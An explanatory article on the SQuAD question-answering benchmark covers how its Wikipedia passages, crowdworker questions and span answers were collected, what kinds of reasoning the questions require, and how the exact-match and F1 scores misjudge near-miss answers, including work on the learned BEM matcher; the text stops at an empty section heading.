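# SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, and its influence on how question answering is evaluated

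## What SQuAD is and why it was made

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, is a collection of 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. It tests reading comprehension, which in this field means reading a text and answering questions about it. In the original version, the answer to every question appears word for word in the paragraph, and a program's task is to pick out those words. Pranav Rajpurkar, Jian Zhang, Konstantin Lopyrev and Percy Liang, all at Stanford University, released SQuAD in 2016 as a benchmark, a shared set of problems with a shared scoring rule, so that research groups could compare their programs directly.

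SQuAD became one of the most widely used tests of reading comprehension. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of progress in AI, shows the best programs' scores rising from far below the human score in August 2016 to just above it in September 2018. By then, Stanford had released a harder version that includes questions the accompanying paragraph does not answer.

### The task

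The paper that introduced the dataset, *SQuAD* (2016), by Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, begins with a short paragraph about precipitation. Its first sentence defines precipitation as condensed water vapor that "falls under gravity". Next comes a list of the main forms: drizzle, rain, sleet, snow, graupel and hail. Then there is an explanation of how droplets grow by colliding with other drops or with ice crystals "within a cloud", and a remark about showers. Three questions go with it:

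- What causes precipitation to fall? Answer: gravity.
- Besides drizzle, rain, snow, sleet and hail, what other main form does precipitation take? Answer: graupel.
- Where do water droplets collide with ice crystals to form precipitation? Answer: within a cloud.

These questions vary in difficulty. For "gravity", Rajpurkar and colleagues describe two steps, finding the words about falling under gravity and then working out that "under" marks a cause here rather than a location. The graupel question takes less reasoning, since a reader who has never heard of graupel can eliminate five of the six names listed. The question about droplets repeats so much of its source sentence (droplets, ice crystals, "collide" for "collision") that a program could find the right sentence by counting shared words, and then would only have to notice that "where" calls for a place.

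The paragraph is called the passage, and the answer may come only from it. A span is an unbroken stretch of words in the passage, such as "gravity" or "within a cloud". Extractive question answering means answering by selecting a span instead of writing new text.

SQuAD gives the program no list of possible answers, so every span in the passage is a candidate. A passage of *n* words contains *n*(*n* + 1)/2 spans. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025), which uses SQuAD for comparison, puts the average passage at about 120 words. A passage of that length has about 7,260 candidates for each question. Most of them, such as "as smaller droplets coalesce via", are not sensible answers, and the program has to learn to reject them.

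SQuAD gives the program the passage, which makes the task much narrower than open-domain question answering, where a program must search a large collection of documents or its own memory. SQuAD is stricter in one respect, though, because the program has only one paragraph in which to find the answer, as Rajpurkar and colleagues point out. In a large collection, the same fact usually appears in several documents, so a search system has several chances to find it.

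Crowdworkers, people who do small paid jobs through a website, wrote the questions and highlighted the answers. Rajpurkar and colleagues divided the 536 Wikipedia articles at random into three sets. A program learns from the training set (442 articles). Its builders use the development set (48 articles) to check progress and choose between designs. The test set (46 articles) is for the final score, and Stanford keeps it hidden. Because each article is in only one set, a program is never tested on an article it trained on.

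*Know What You Don't Know* (2018), by Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, lists 87,599, 10,570 and 9,533 questions in the three parts. The total of 107,702 is 83 short of the usually cited figure, a difference too small to affect any result.

### The reading tests that came before

Computer scientists had long tested machines on children's reading exercises. In 1972 Eugene Charniak proposed a way to answer questions about children's stories. In 1999 Lynette Hirschman and colleagues collected 600 questions from real exercises for third to sixth graders, and their program, which mostly matched words, picked the right sentence about 40 percent of the time.

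MCTest was the most careful of the later tests. Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013) had crowdworkers write 660 short stories using words a seven-year-old would know, with four questions per story and four possible answers per question. One story is about a turtle named James who pulls the pudding off the shelves of a grocery store, orders fifteen bags of fries at a restaurant and goes home without paying. One of the questions is what he did after he ordered the fries.

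The stories are fiction so that a program can't look up the answers, and the questions are multiple choice so that a machine can mark them. Richardson and colleagues required at least two of the four questions to draw on more than one sentence, to keep plain word matching from solving the test.

MCTest was too small, with four questions on each of 660 stories, or 2,640 in total. A neural network learns a task by adjusting many internal numbers until its outputs fit the training examples, and if there are few examples, it can fit them without learning anything general. Wang and Jiang's *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer* (2016) describes one of the earliest networks for SQuAD, which has about 882,000 of these numbers in its smaller form. That is over 330 for every question in MCTest, even if all of them were used for training, compared with about ten for every question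 in the SQuAD training set.

Cost was probably not the main reason MCTest stayed small. Richardson and colleagues put the total cost at four dollars per story and thought their method would scale to at least 5,000 stories, or 20,000 questions for about $20,000. But when Rajpurkar and colleagues surveyed the field three years later, MCTest still had its original 2,640 questions.

In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) avoided the labor of writing questions by hand by having a program make them. The news sites of CNN and the Daily Mail publish a few bullet points with each story, restating parts of it in different words. The program turns a bullet point into a question by blanking out one name, which must then be recovered from the story. For example, a bullet point in a Daily Mail story about the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson reported that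 a producer would not press charges against him, and the program blanked out the producer's name. Researchers call such fill-in-the-blank items cloze questions. About 313,000 articles yielded roughly 1.4 million of them.

Many blanks were easy to fill without reading the story. Anyone can see that the missing word in a headline about a bra that helps to beat breast X is "cancer". Hermann and colleagues therefore replaced every name with a code such as "ent193" and reshuffled the codes each time a program loaded the item, so that the answer could be found only in the story. This worked, but it made the items strange to read. It also relied on software to decide which names and phrases refer to the same person, and that software makes mistakes. Some shortcuts remained too, since the name that occurs most often in a CNN story is the right answer 30.5 percent of the time.

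Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, were the first to check how much reading the items required, going through 100 random CNN items by hand. In 54 of them, the question copied or paraphrased a single sentence of the story. Another 19 could be answered from partial clues, such as a shared word or concept, and only 2 required putting several sentences together. They judged the other 25 more or less unanswerable, 8 because the software had mixed up who was who and 17 because they were ambiguous or too hard even for a person.

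If a quarter of the items have no findable answer, a perfect reader can score only around 75 percent, plus some lucky guesses. Chen and colleagues' neural network scored 73.6 percent on the CNN test set. On the hand-checked sample, it answered 70 of the 75 answerable items correctly.

Because the sample had only 100 items, the true share of bad items could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 35 percent. Chen and colleagues also did not hand-check the Daily Mail items, which make up most of the collection. Still, averaging the predictions of five networks raised the CNN score only to 77.6 percent, about where progress should stall if their estimate is right.

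Rajpurkar and colleagues built their case for a new dataset on exactly this pair of problems. The hand-made tests were too small for modern methods. The big ones were "semi-synthetic" and, on the evidence from Chen and colleagues, close to used up. A selection from their survey shows the hole in the middle:

| Dataset | Source of the questions | Form of the answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest (2013) | crowdworkers | one of four choices | 2,640 |
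| WikiQA (2015) | search-engine queries | a sentence | 3,047 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (2015) | a program, from news summaries | one name | 1.4 million |
| Children's Book Test (2015) | a program, from children's books | one missing word | 688,000 |
| SQuAD (2016) | crowdworkers | any span of the passage | 107,785 |

Rajpurkar and colleagues describe SQuAD as "almost two orders of magnitude" larger than earlier hand-labeled sets such as MCTest. This is generous, since SQuAD has about 41 times as many questions as MCTest. But it was large enough to train neural networks. By August 2016, about two months after the release, Wang and Jiang had trained one on it that clearly beat the Stanford group's own program, which relied on hand-designed features.

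SQuAD also left systems room to improve, which CNN/Daily Mail no longer did. In a blog post on the project, *The Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, Rajpurkar (2017) takes from an older question-answering competition the rule that a useful test is neither too easy nor too hard for the technology of its day, because nobody learns anything if every system does well or every system does badly.

### Why the answers are spans

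Requiring every answer to be a span was a compromise between two goals. One was to have many possible answers, so that guessing would fail. Random guessing scores 25 percent on a four-way multiple-choice test and about 4 percent on a CNN story with around 26 names to choose from. On SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues found that it exactly matched a correct answer only 1.3 percent of the time, even though they made guessing easier by limiting it to grammatical phrases.

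They also wanted cheap, automatic marking. If people or programs write answers in their own words, somebody has to judge whether differently worded answers mean the same thing. When the right answer and the program's answer both come from the same paragraph, a short script can compare the words.

Spans can be any length and need not be names. Wang and Jiang reproduce a passage about the inventor Nikola Tesla, for which the question "Why did Tesla go to Karlovac?" has the answer "attend school at the Higher Real Gymnasium". Most neural systems of the time could not have produced that answer, because they either needed a list of candidates or assumed that the answer was a single word. The format therefore led people to design new kinds of network. Rajpurkar also argues that it is natural for search engines, which can often find the right document but must then find the shortest piece of it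 that answers the user.

Requiring every answer to be a span of the passage rules out whole classes of question. Unlike MCTest, SQuAD can't include a question like "How many candies did Susan eat?" when the reader has to add up numbers and the total never appears in the story. Plain yes-or-no questions don't fit either, since a passage rarely contains the word "yes". Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledge that span questions are more constrained than the interpretive ones in advanced school exams, but argue that the questions and answers they collected are still diverse. That is true, but the format excludes questions that require a reader to combine, count or judge, which are a large part of comprehension testing in school exams.

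### Versions

SQuAD exists in three versions, and the first two came out so close together that people often treat them as one.

| Version | Date | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | June 2016 | 107,785 questions, all with an answer in the passage |
| 1.1 | by August 2016 | same reported size |
| 2.0 | mid-2018 | 151,054 questions: 97,279 with an answer in the passage, 53,775 without |

The experiments in the original paper use version 1.0. Wang and Jiang were already using 1.1 in August 2016, and Stanford's public leaderboard for the original task also uses 1.1. Stanford's earliest leaderboard entries for version 2.0 date from 30 May 2018. Rajpurkar and colleagues called the 2018 dataset SQuADRUN in the conference version of their paper, but then dropped the name.

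Version 2.0 has fewer questions than version 1.1 and the new unanswerable questions combined, because Rajpurkar and colleagues removed some of both. They dropped every article without unanswerable questions from the development and test sets, and they discarded questions from people who had written only a few on an article.

### Three meanings of "overlap"

The word "overlap" appears throughout the research on SQuAD, with three separate meanings.

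- Question-passage overlap is the wording that a question shares with the sentence that answers it. When it is high, a program can find the answer by matching words. Researchers measure it in different ways. In *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading*, the comparison is with the entire passage, and on average 53 percent of the words in a SQuAD question occur there. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (2018), the count goes sentence by sentence and leaves out common words such as "the".
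- Overlap between a system's answer and a reference answer, the one a crowdworker marked, is a way of scoring. The usual measure is token F1, which runs from 0 to 1. A program that answers "under gravity" where the reference is "gravity" shares one word with it and gets partial credit.
- Train-test answer overlap occurs when the answer to a test question is also the answer to some question in the training data. If "Germany" is an answer in both, a program may produce it at test time from memory, without having read the passage properly or at all.

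## How the passages, questions and answers were collected

To build SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues chose paragraphs from Wikipedia, paid crowdworkers to write questions about them and highlight the answers, and then paid more crowdworkers to answer the development and test questions again. The questions overlap with the passages because the writers had the passages on screen while they worked.

### Choosing the passages

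Rajpurkar and colleagues drew 536 articles uniformly at random from the 10,000 Wikipedia pages with the highest PageRank. A page's PageRank is the probability that a visitor who keeps clicking links at random ends up there, so a page ranks high if many other pages link to it. The programmer Nayuki calculated this for about 10.7 million pages in *Computing Wikipedia’s internal PageRanks* and published the top 10,000 on the Project Nayuki website.

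The ranking used to select SQuAD's articles favors subjects that other articles have a reason to mention, and it does not count readers. The 48 development articles listed on the SQuAD website include nine places (among them Warsaw, Kenya, Fresno and the Rhine) and only three people (Nikola Tesla, Martin Luther and Genghis Khan). The rest range from *Prime number* and *Packet switching* to *Doctor Who* and *Ctenophora*, the comb jellies. Only about one page in a thousand made Nayuki's list, so minor villages and little-known footballers had almost no chance of selection.

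Rajpurkar and colleagues then split the articles into paragraphs and discarded images, figures and tables. This left 23,215 paragraphs, or about 43 per article. Their paper gives a minimum paragraph length of 500 characters, roughly 80 words, but they added this rule midway through the collection, according to Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), who repeated the process with the original code for *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. Passages in the copy of the training set on Hugging Face, a dataset-hosting website, range from 151 to about 3,700 characters.

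Because Rajpurkar and colleagues split the data by article, the 10,570 development questions cover only 48 subjects, at about 220 questions each.

### Writing the questions

Rajpurkar and colleagues hired the writers through Daemo, a crowdsourcing marketplace, now closed, that drew its workers from the much larger Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers had to live in the United States or Canada, have completed at least 1,000 tasks, and have had 97 percent of their work accepted. The job paid $9 an hour, and workers left positive comments about it on Turkopticon, a site where they review employers.

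Each worker saw a paragraph, typed a question into a box and highlighted the answer in the paragraph. One screen shows a paragraph about oxygen and asks for five questions in around four minutes. Four or three were allowed, but this was marked as "worse". The answer had to be the smallest piece of the paragraph that answered the question. Rajpurkar and colleagues encouraged hard questions and asked workers to avoid the paragraph's own words, repeating that reminder above every paragraph. They also disabled copying and pasting. Before starting, workers saw a sample paragraph with good and bad questions and the reasons each was good or bad.

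At four minutes a paragraph, the whole collection comes to about 1,550 hours of work and $14,000 in wages, or 13 cents a question, compared with about a dollar a question for MCTest. The comparison is rough because the SQuAD figure leaves out platform fees and the extra answers, but the low cost helps explain how a university group could afford 100,000 questions.

Working this fast probably reduced the variety in wording. Writing five questions in four minutes leaves 48 seconds for each, including the time to read the paragraph, and the writers averaged 4.6 questions per paragraph. The quickest way to write a question is to take a sentence, remove one fact and put "who" or "what" in its place. The request for five questions therefore worked against the request for hard questions in the worker's own words.

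A question about *Martin Luther*, one of the development articles, shows how rewording a passage could change its meaning. The passage describes the dispute over Luther's theses as among the first in history in which the printing press played a part. The question written from it was "What device was one of the first to aid a controversy?", which makes the device the early case instead of the controversy. All three recorded answers are still "printing press", because the words shared with the passage make the right sentence easy to find.

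*Learning to Ask* (2017), a paper on programs that write questions, measures the shared wording. It pairs each training question with the sentence that contains its answer, then calculates the percentage of the question's words that also appear in that sentence, not counting very common words such as "the" as matches. For most pairs, the figure is over 50 percent. About 6.67 percent of pairs have no matching words, mostly because of recording errors rather than complete rephrasing. SQuAD stores the position in the passage where each answer starts, and if that position is wrong, the question can be paired with the wrong sentence.

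Rajpurkar and colleagues report no comparison with questions written without the reminder and the paste block, so it is unclear how much these measures reduced copying.

Each task covered an entire article. For an article of 43 paragraphs, one person would work for nearly three hours and write up to 215 questions. When Miller and colleagues repeated the collection, they gave each worker at most five paragraphs, because workers preferred smaller jobs. In the original data, one writer's habits can run through a whole article, and the development set has only 48 articles to average them over.

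The cleaning for version 1.1 was light. According to Miller and colleagues, who copied the steps, it tidied the spaces in answers, removed malformed answers, and dropped any article left with fewer than two questions per paragraph on average. Some faulty questions remained, and those in the Hugging Face copy range in length from one character to about 25,700.

### Questions that lean on the passage

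A question writer who can see the passage, and knows that the reader will see it too, does not need to specify exactly what the question is about. *GermanQuAD and GermanDPR* (2021), which describes a German counterpart to SQuAD, contrasts the SQuAD question "When did Israel join the OECD?", which makes sense by itself, with "What year did Albert die?", which does not identify which Albert it means.

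Some questions that look complete have the same problem. One asks in what year Luther got his degree, and all three recorded answers are 1505, the year of his master's, which is the only degree mentioned in that passage. Later passages in the same article mention two bachelor's degrees, from 1508 and 1509, and a doctorate from 1512. Another asks where Luther went to school, and the expected answer is the University of Erfurt, although the preceding passage names the towns where he attended three Latin schools.

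Christopher Manning, who teaches language processing at Stanford, lists among SQuAD's limitations that its questions are "not genuine information needs" (Manning 2019, *Lecture 10*). Someone who really wants to know something has not yet seen the answer, may not know the terms a good source would use, and can't be sure the source has the answer. Manning adds that the wording and grammar of SQuAD questions match the text around the answer more closely than they would in real life.

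Questions that depend on the passage are useful in a test of reading, though, because a program can't answer "What year did Albert die?" from memory. Hermann and colleagues had to replace every name with a code to get that effect in the CNN/Daily Mail data. The same question is useless without the passage, which became a problem once researchers started to use SQuAD for open-domain question answering, where the program isn't given one. Manning still judges the dataset favorably overall, calling it "well-targeted, well-structured, clean".

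### Marking the answers again

Training questions have only the question writer's answer. For each development and test question, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least two more. The new workers saw an article's paragraphs and questions but not the original answers, and had to select the shortest span that answered each question. The suggested pace was five questions in two minutes, and workers were paid the same $9 an hour. If no span answered a question, they could submit it without an answer.

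About 520 questions in the development and test sets, or 2.6 percent, were left blank by at least one of the additional crowdworkers. The number of questions that truly have no answer could be lower, because a single worker may have left a question blank out of haste. It could also be higher, if some workers guessed instead of leaving a question blank.

The extra answers allow for more than one correct response, and Rajpurkar and colleagues also used them to calculate a human score. The answers often differ in length. The three recorded answers to a question about what Luther felt he had made of Christ are "jailer and hangman", "jailer" and "jailer and hangman of my poor soul". Sometimes the workers disagree about the answer itself. When asked what Luther devoted all his attention to, two chose the Augustinian order and one chose "fasting, long hours in prayer, pilgrimage, and frequent confession".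 The passage supports both, since it describes him as dedicated to the order and devoted to fasting and prayer.

### What kinds of question and answer came out

Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted the development answers by type, using software that labels parts of speech, phrases and names.

| Type of answer | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 12.9% | Thomas Coke |
| Place | 4.4% | Germany |
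| Other name | 15.3% | ABC Sports |
| Date | 8.9% | 19 October 1512 |
| Other number | 10.9% | 12 |
| Common noun phrase | 31.8% | property damage |
| Verb phrase | 5.5% | returned to Earth |
| Adjective phrase | 3.9% | second-largest |
| Clause | 3.7% | to avoid trivialization |
| Other | 2.7% | quietly |

Names make up 32.6 percent of SQuAD's answers, and dates and other numbers make up 19.8 percent. The answers are more varied than those in the CNN/Daily Mail data, which are all names. Still, more than half are short facts of the kind asked in quizzes, and only 9.2 percent are verb phrases or clauses, which would include many explanations.

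In the paper introducing CoQA, a dataset of conversations about passages, Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018) did a similar count for SQuAD 2.0. They found that nearly half of the questions are "what" questions, and that the average question has 10.1 words and the average answer 3.2. Names, numbers and dates together made up 59.5 percent of answers, against 52.4 percent here, a gap that different software and a different version of the data could easily explain.

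Rajpurkar and colleagues took four questions from each of the 48 development articles and labeled all 192 by hand for the kind of reasoning they require. A question could get more than one label, so the percentages for the labels add up to more than 100.

| Label | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different sentence structure | 64.1% | The question asks which Shakespeare scholar is on the faculty; the sentence has the name in a list of staff |
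| Synonyms | 33.3% | "called" in the question, "referred to" in the sentence |
| World knowledge | 9.1% | The reader must know that the European Parliament is a governing body |
| Several sentences | 13.6% | The sentence begins with "They", meaning some museum galleries named earlier |
| Ambiguous | 6.1% | The question asks for "the main goal" of punishment; the sentence gives "a major goal" |

Rajpurkar and colleagues stress that every question in the sample differed from its answer sentence in wording or structure, but even swapping "referred to" for "called" counts as a difference. The share of questions that require several sentences is a better measure of how much reading SQuAD demands. It is only 13.6 percent, give or take about five points in a sample this small, and it includes cases like the museum one, where the reader just has to work out what "they" refers to. Manning likewise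 finds barely any questions that combine facts from several sentences in a deeper way.

### Syntactic divergence

Labeling 10,000 questions by hand is impractical, so Rajpurkar and colleagues also devised a measure that a program can calculate, called syntactic divergence. It compares the grammar of a question with that of the sentence that answers it and ignores word choice.

The calculation needs a dependency parse, a diagram in which software draws an arrow from each word to the words that depend on it and labels the arrow with the grammatical relation. In "Students thronged to Wittenberg", one arrow runs from "thronged" to "Students" with the label *nsubj*, for subject. Another runs from "thronged" to "Wittenberg" with the label *nmod*, for a noun that modifies another word. The program then works as follows:

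1. It finds the anchors, which are the words that the question and the sentence share.
2. For each anchor, it traces the path through the question's diagram from the anchor to the question word, such as "who".
3. It traces the path through the sentence's diagram from the same anchor to the answer.
4. It strips the words from both paths, leaving only the relations, and counts the fewest insertions and deletions that turn one path into the other. This count is the edit distance.
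5. It takes the smallest count over all the anchors.

In symbols, for a question *q* and an answer sentence *s*,

divergence(*q*, *s*) = min over anchors *a* of edit(path in *q* from *a* to the question word, path in *s* from *a* to the answer).

Their example comes from the Luther article. The question is "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?" and the sentence is "Students thronged to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak." With "Wittenberg" as the anchor, the paths are:

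- Question: Wittenberg ←*nmod*– went –*nsubj*→ Who
- Sentence: Wittenberg ←*nmod*– thronged –*nsubj*→ Students

With the words removed, both paths go up an *nmod* arrow and down an *nsubj* arrow, so the edit distance is 0. "Luther", "hear" and "speak" are also anchors, but they can't give a smaller distance. If the answer were the verb's object instead of its subject, the last relation would differ, and changing it would take one deletion and one insertion, for a distance of 2.

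At the other end, one question with a distance of 6 asks what impact the high school education movement had on the presence of skilled workers. The sentence containing the answer mentions only that there was "an increase in skilled workers" during the movement, so the reader has to recognize the increase as the impact. The question and the sentence also have very different structures.

Rajpurkar and colleagues found a wide range of distances across the dataset, which is fair evidence that the question writers did more than swap in question words. The measure is crude, however, because it ignores the words themselves, so changing "thronged" to "went" adds nothing to the distance. It also keeps only the minimum distance for each question, so a single well-placed shared word can hide a lot of rewriting elsewhere. Rajpurkar and colleagues point out that a question with a low distance can still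 be hard, since other phrases in the passage may fit the same pattern. The Wittenberg question is easy, though. Six of its eight words appear in the sentence in the same order, and all three recorded answers are "Students".

### What a single span can't answer

The question writers had to highlight an answer in the passage for every question. If they thought of a good question that no span of the passage could answer, they had to drop or change it, and the dataset does not record how often this happened.

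Comparing SQuAD with *CoQA* gives some idea of what SQuAD lacks. In *CoQA*, one crowdworker asked questions about a passage, and another highlighted the part that supported the answer, then replied in free text. Reddy and colleagues found that 11.1 percent of the *CoQA* answers were "yes" and 8.7 percent "no", compared with 0.0 and 0.1 percent in SQuAD. Questions that start with "did", "was", "is" or "does" are common in *CoQA* but absent from their breakdown of SQuAD. Even ignoring punctuation and capital letters, 33.2 percent of the *CoQA* answers do not occur in the passage as a span.

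That third is not a direct estimate of what SQuAD lost. Conversations invite quick yes-or-no follow-ups, which raise the figure. But Reddy and colleagues wanted answers to stick to the passage's vocabulary, so they copied the highlighted text into the answer box for answerers to edit, which lowers it.

Answers in SQuAD are spans of text from the passage, so a counting question can be included only if the passage states the number. For example, the answer to a training question about the number of student newspapers at Notre Dame is "three" because the passage mentions "three newspapers". A list of names must also appear as one continuous span. In a *CoQA* story about a woman's eightieth birthday, the visitors are her granddaughter Annie, her daughter Melanie and Melanie's husband Josh. The question of who is coming has no span answer because the names are spread over two sentences with other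 words between them.

"Why" questions have the same limit. SQuAD can include a question about why the friar Johann Tetzel was seeking money in Germany, because the passage states that the money was to rebuild St. Peter's Basilica. If a passage describes two events and leaves the reader to infer that one caused the other, there may be no words to highlight. Manning lists implicit reasons, along with yes-or-no and counting questions, among the things SQuAD leaves out.

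## How an answer is scored, and where word overlap misjudges it

The SQuAD scoring script reports two scores. Exact match (EM) is the share of questions on which the system's answer equals a reference answer after simple clean-up, and token F1 gives partial credit for words shared with a reference answer. The script does not use the question or the passage, so it marks some correct answers wrong and gives credit to some incorrect ones.

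### The official script

Hugging Face hosts a copy of the official scoring script for version 1.1. Before it compares anything, the script cleans the system's answer and every reference answer in this order:

1. It changes all letters to lower case.
2. It deletes punctuation marks.
3. It deletes the words "a", "an" and "the".
4. It closes up any extra spaces.

For exact match, the script checks whether the two cleaned answers are identical and gives 1 or 0. For F1, it splits both into words and counts how many they share. Word order makes no difference, and a repeated word counts as shared only as often as it occurs in both answers. If the system's answer has *a* words, the reference has *r* words and they share *s* words, then

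precision = *s* / *a*

recall = *s* / *r*

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × *s* / (*a* + *r*)

Precision falls when the system adds words that the reference lacks, and recall falls when it leaves out words that the reference has. If the two answers share no words, F1 is 0.

The script scores the system's answer against each of the question's reference answers and keeps the best result, separately for EM and F1. It then averages over all *N* questions:

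EM = (100 / *N*) × sum over questions of the best exact match

F1 = (100 / *N*) × sum over questions of the best F1

Asked what Luther felt he had made of Christ, a system that answers "hangman" gets an F1 of 2 × 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.5 against "jailer and hangman", 0 against "jailer" and 0.25 against "jailer and hangman of my poor soul". Its F1 for the question is the highest of these, 0.5, and its exact match is 0. A question the system doesn't answer scores 0 and still counts in *N*. Version 2.0 has a separate rule for systems that abstain.

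The clean-up deletes punctuation without leaving a space, so "Napoleon's" becomes "napoleons", which does not match "napoleon". It also turns "1.4 million" into "14 million", so the two figures count as an exact match. It removes every lone "a" as an article, so "vitamin A" becomes "vitamin". These cases are rare in SQuAD, since a system can only copy text from the passage.

### Two answers with the same score

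F1 gives every word the same weight, though some words matter much more than others. Rajpurkar and colleagues give "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough" as a typical example of a harmless difference between two crowdworkers' answers to the same question. They also list "19 October 1512" as a sample answer. The table shows the F1 scores of the longer monsoon answer against the shorter one, and of a date that is wrong by a year against the correct date.

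| | Acceptable answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | monsoon trough | 19 October 1512 |
| System's answer | movement of the monsoon trough | 19 October 1513 |
| Words after clean-up | 4 | 3 |
| Shared words | 2 | 2 |
| Precision | 2/4 | 2/3 |
| Recall | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |

Neither score separates the true answer from the false one. Changing the pass mark for F1 doesn't help, because both answers pass or both fail. *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar pair, each with an F1 of 0.5: "Joseph Biden" for "Joe Biden", which is right, and "2021" for "Jan 20, 2021", which it counts as wrong because the question asks when Biden became president.

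The problem gets worse when right and wrong answers look alike by design. Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation*, tested F1 on ROPES, a dataset whose questions usually offer two possible answers, such as "tip A or tip B". When the right answer was "tip B" and the system chose "tip A", human raters scored the answer 1 out of 5, but its F1 was 0.66. F1 would be 0.5 if both words were kept, but SQuAD's clean-up script deletes the "A" as an article, which leaves "tip" with perfect precision. Chen and colleagues still judged F1 a reasonable measure for many datasets with span answers.

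### Asking people about the near misses

Measuring how often the scores are wrong on SQuAD itself requires someone to read the answers. Bulian, Buck and colleagues at Google Research did this on a large scale in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022). They first set a standard for raters, under which a system's answer can replace the reference if, given the question and the passage, it has at least the same relevant information and adds nothing misleading or needlessly long.

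This relation, which they call answer equivalence, is asymmetric. A system's answer can improve on the reference and still pass. For a question about which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency in people, the reference is "HIV/AIDS", and raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication". If the longer answer were the reference, "HIV/AIDS" would omit the medication. F1 is the same in either direction, because swapping the answers only swaps precision and recall.

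Raters saw the question, the passage, the reference and the system's answer, and worked through up to four yes-or-no questions:

1. Is the system's answer completely different from the reference?
2. Would it give the person asking at least the same information, with nothing important missing and nothing misleading or superfluous added?
3. Does it remove important information?
4. Does it add misleading or excessive information?

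The task ended when a rater answered "yes" to question 1 or question 2. A "yes" to question 2 meant the rater judged the answer equivalent. Raters used questions 3 and 4 to record what was wrong with the answers that failed. Bulian and colleagues first used a much shorter version of question 2, but it confused raters too often.

To get system answers for the training set, they split the questions into five parts and trained a language model called ALBERT five times, leaving out a different part each time. Each copy then answered the questions it had not seen. For the development set, they used BiDAF, a neural network from 2016, and two much stronger language models, XLNet (2019) and Luke (2020). In both sets, they threw out every answer that exactly matched a reference, and raters judged the rest, producing 23,260 ratings of 17,655 pairs of answers. When two raters judged the same development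 pair, they agreed 92 percent of the time.

Raters found 55 percent of the pairs equivalent, even though all of them had failed exact match. The table shows some answers that F1 scores misleadingly.

| Question about | Reference | System's answer | F1 | Is the answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806 | Napoleon's | Napoleon | 0 | Yes |
| Expected sea-level rise by 2100 | 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | 0 | Yes |
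| Who Tesla thought would run the future world | women | Queen Bees | 0 | Yes |
| Types of teachers retiring the most | secondary school teachers | secondary school | 0.8 | Yes |
| Southern California's weather, apart from sunny days | infrequent rain | rain | 0.67 | No |
| The believed relationship between NP and co-NP | NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | 0.83 | No |

To accept "secondary school", a reader needs to see the question, which already mentions teachers. To accept "Queen Bees", the reader also needs the passage, where Tesla uses the phrase as a metaphor for women in power. But when Bulian and colleagues checked 100 random pairs, only two or three required a close look at the passage.

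One example is a yes-or-no question that got into SQuAD against the rules. It asks whether Tesla graduated from university, and the reference answer is "no", a word the passage contains in an unrelated remark that Tesla worked long hours with no Sundays excepted. If XLNet or any other system that selects spans answers "He never graduated from the university", it is right but gets an F1 of 0 because its answer shares no words with the reference.

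Most completely wrong answers share no words with the reference, so an F1 of 0 is a fair warning sign. Bulian and colleagues found a similar mix of equivalent and non-equivalent answers at every level of F1 above 0, so a score of 0.6 is little evidence that an answer is better than one that scores 0.3.

### BEM, a matcher trained on the ratings

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so Bulian and colleagues trained a program to predict them. They started from BERT, a Google language model that researchers often adapt to new tasks, and trained it on the 9,090 rated pairs from the training set. The resulting program, BERT matching (BEM), takes the question, the reference and the system's answer, and estimates whether a rater would find the two answers equivalent. Training took less than five minutes on one of Google's AI chips.

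They also varied the input to BEM. On answers from XLNet, its judgments matched the raters' 89.3 percent of the time when the input was only the two answers, and 90.7 percent when it also included the question. Adding the passage lowered the figure to 89.5 percent. They think this is probably because few training pairs depend on the passage, those few are hard for raters too, and most of a long passage is irrelevant.

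On 5,831 test pairs from the development set, BEM agreed with the raters 89.7 percent of the time. F1 agreed 76.0 percent of the time when a score of 0.5 counted as a pass. Exact match agreed 54.7 percent of the time, which is just the share of pairs the raters rejected, because the data include only pairs that exact match rejects.

F1 agreed with the raters more often, 82.9 percent of the time, with the cut-off that worked best on the training pairs, about 0.2. So about half of BEM's lead over F1 came from an unsuitable cut-off. A cut-off of 0.2 accepts almost any answer that shares a word with a short reference, which again suggests that F1 is useful mostly for detecting whether there is any overlap.

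BEM needs fewer reference answers than F1 because it can give credit to a good answer that no crowdworker marked. When Bulian and colleagues scored Luke on the development set with one reference answer per question instead of an average of three, its F1 fell from 95.0 to 87.3, while its BEM score fell from 97.0 to 93.0. This matters for datasets that lack the budget to collect several answers per question.

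They also used the ratings to measure how many possible answers a system must return for the set to contain a correct one 90 percent of the time. If only SQuAD's own references count as correct, Luke needs an average of 11.3 answers per question. If answers that the raters found equivalent also count, it needs 4.3. Using BEM's predictions also gives 4.3, without new ratings, while using F1 gives 6.9.

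BEM also did fairly well in a small test on open-domain question answering. Bulian and colleagues took 300 answers to questions people had typed into Google, left out exact matches, and found that BEM agreed with their own judgment on 87 percent. But because BEM was trained only on copied spans, it tends to accept answers that add specific details, including details made up by systems that generate text.

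### Semantic answer similarity

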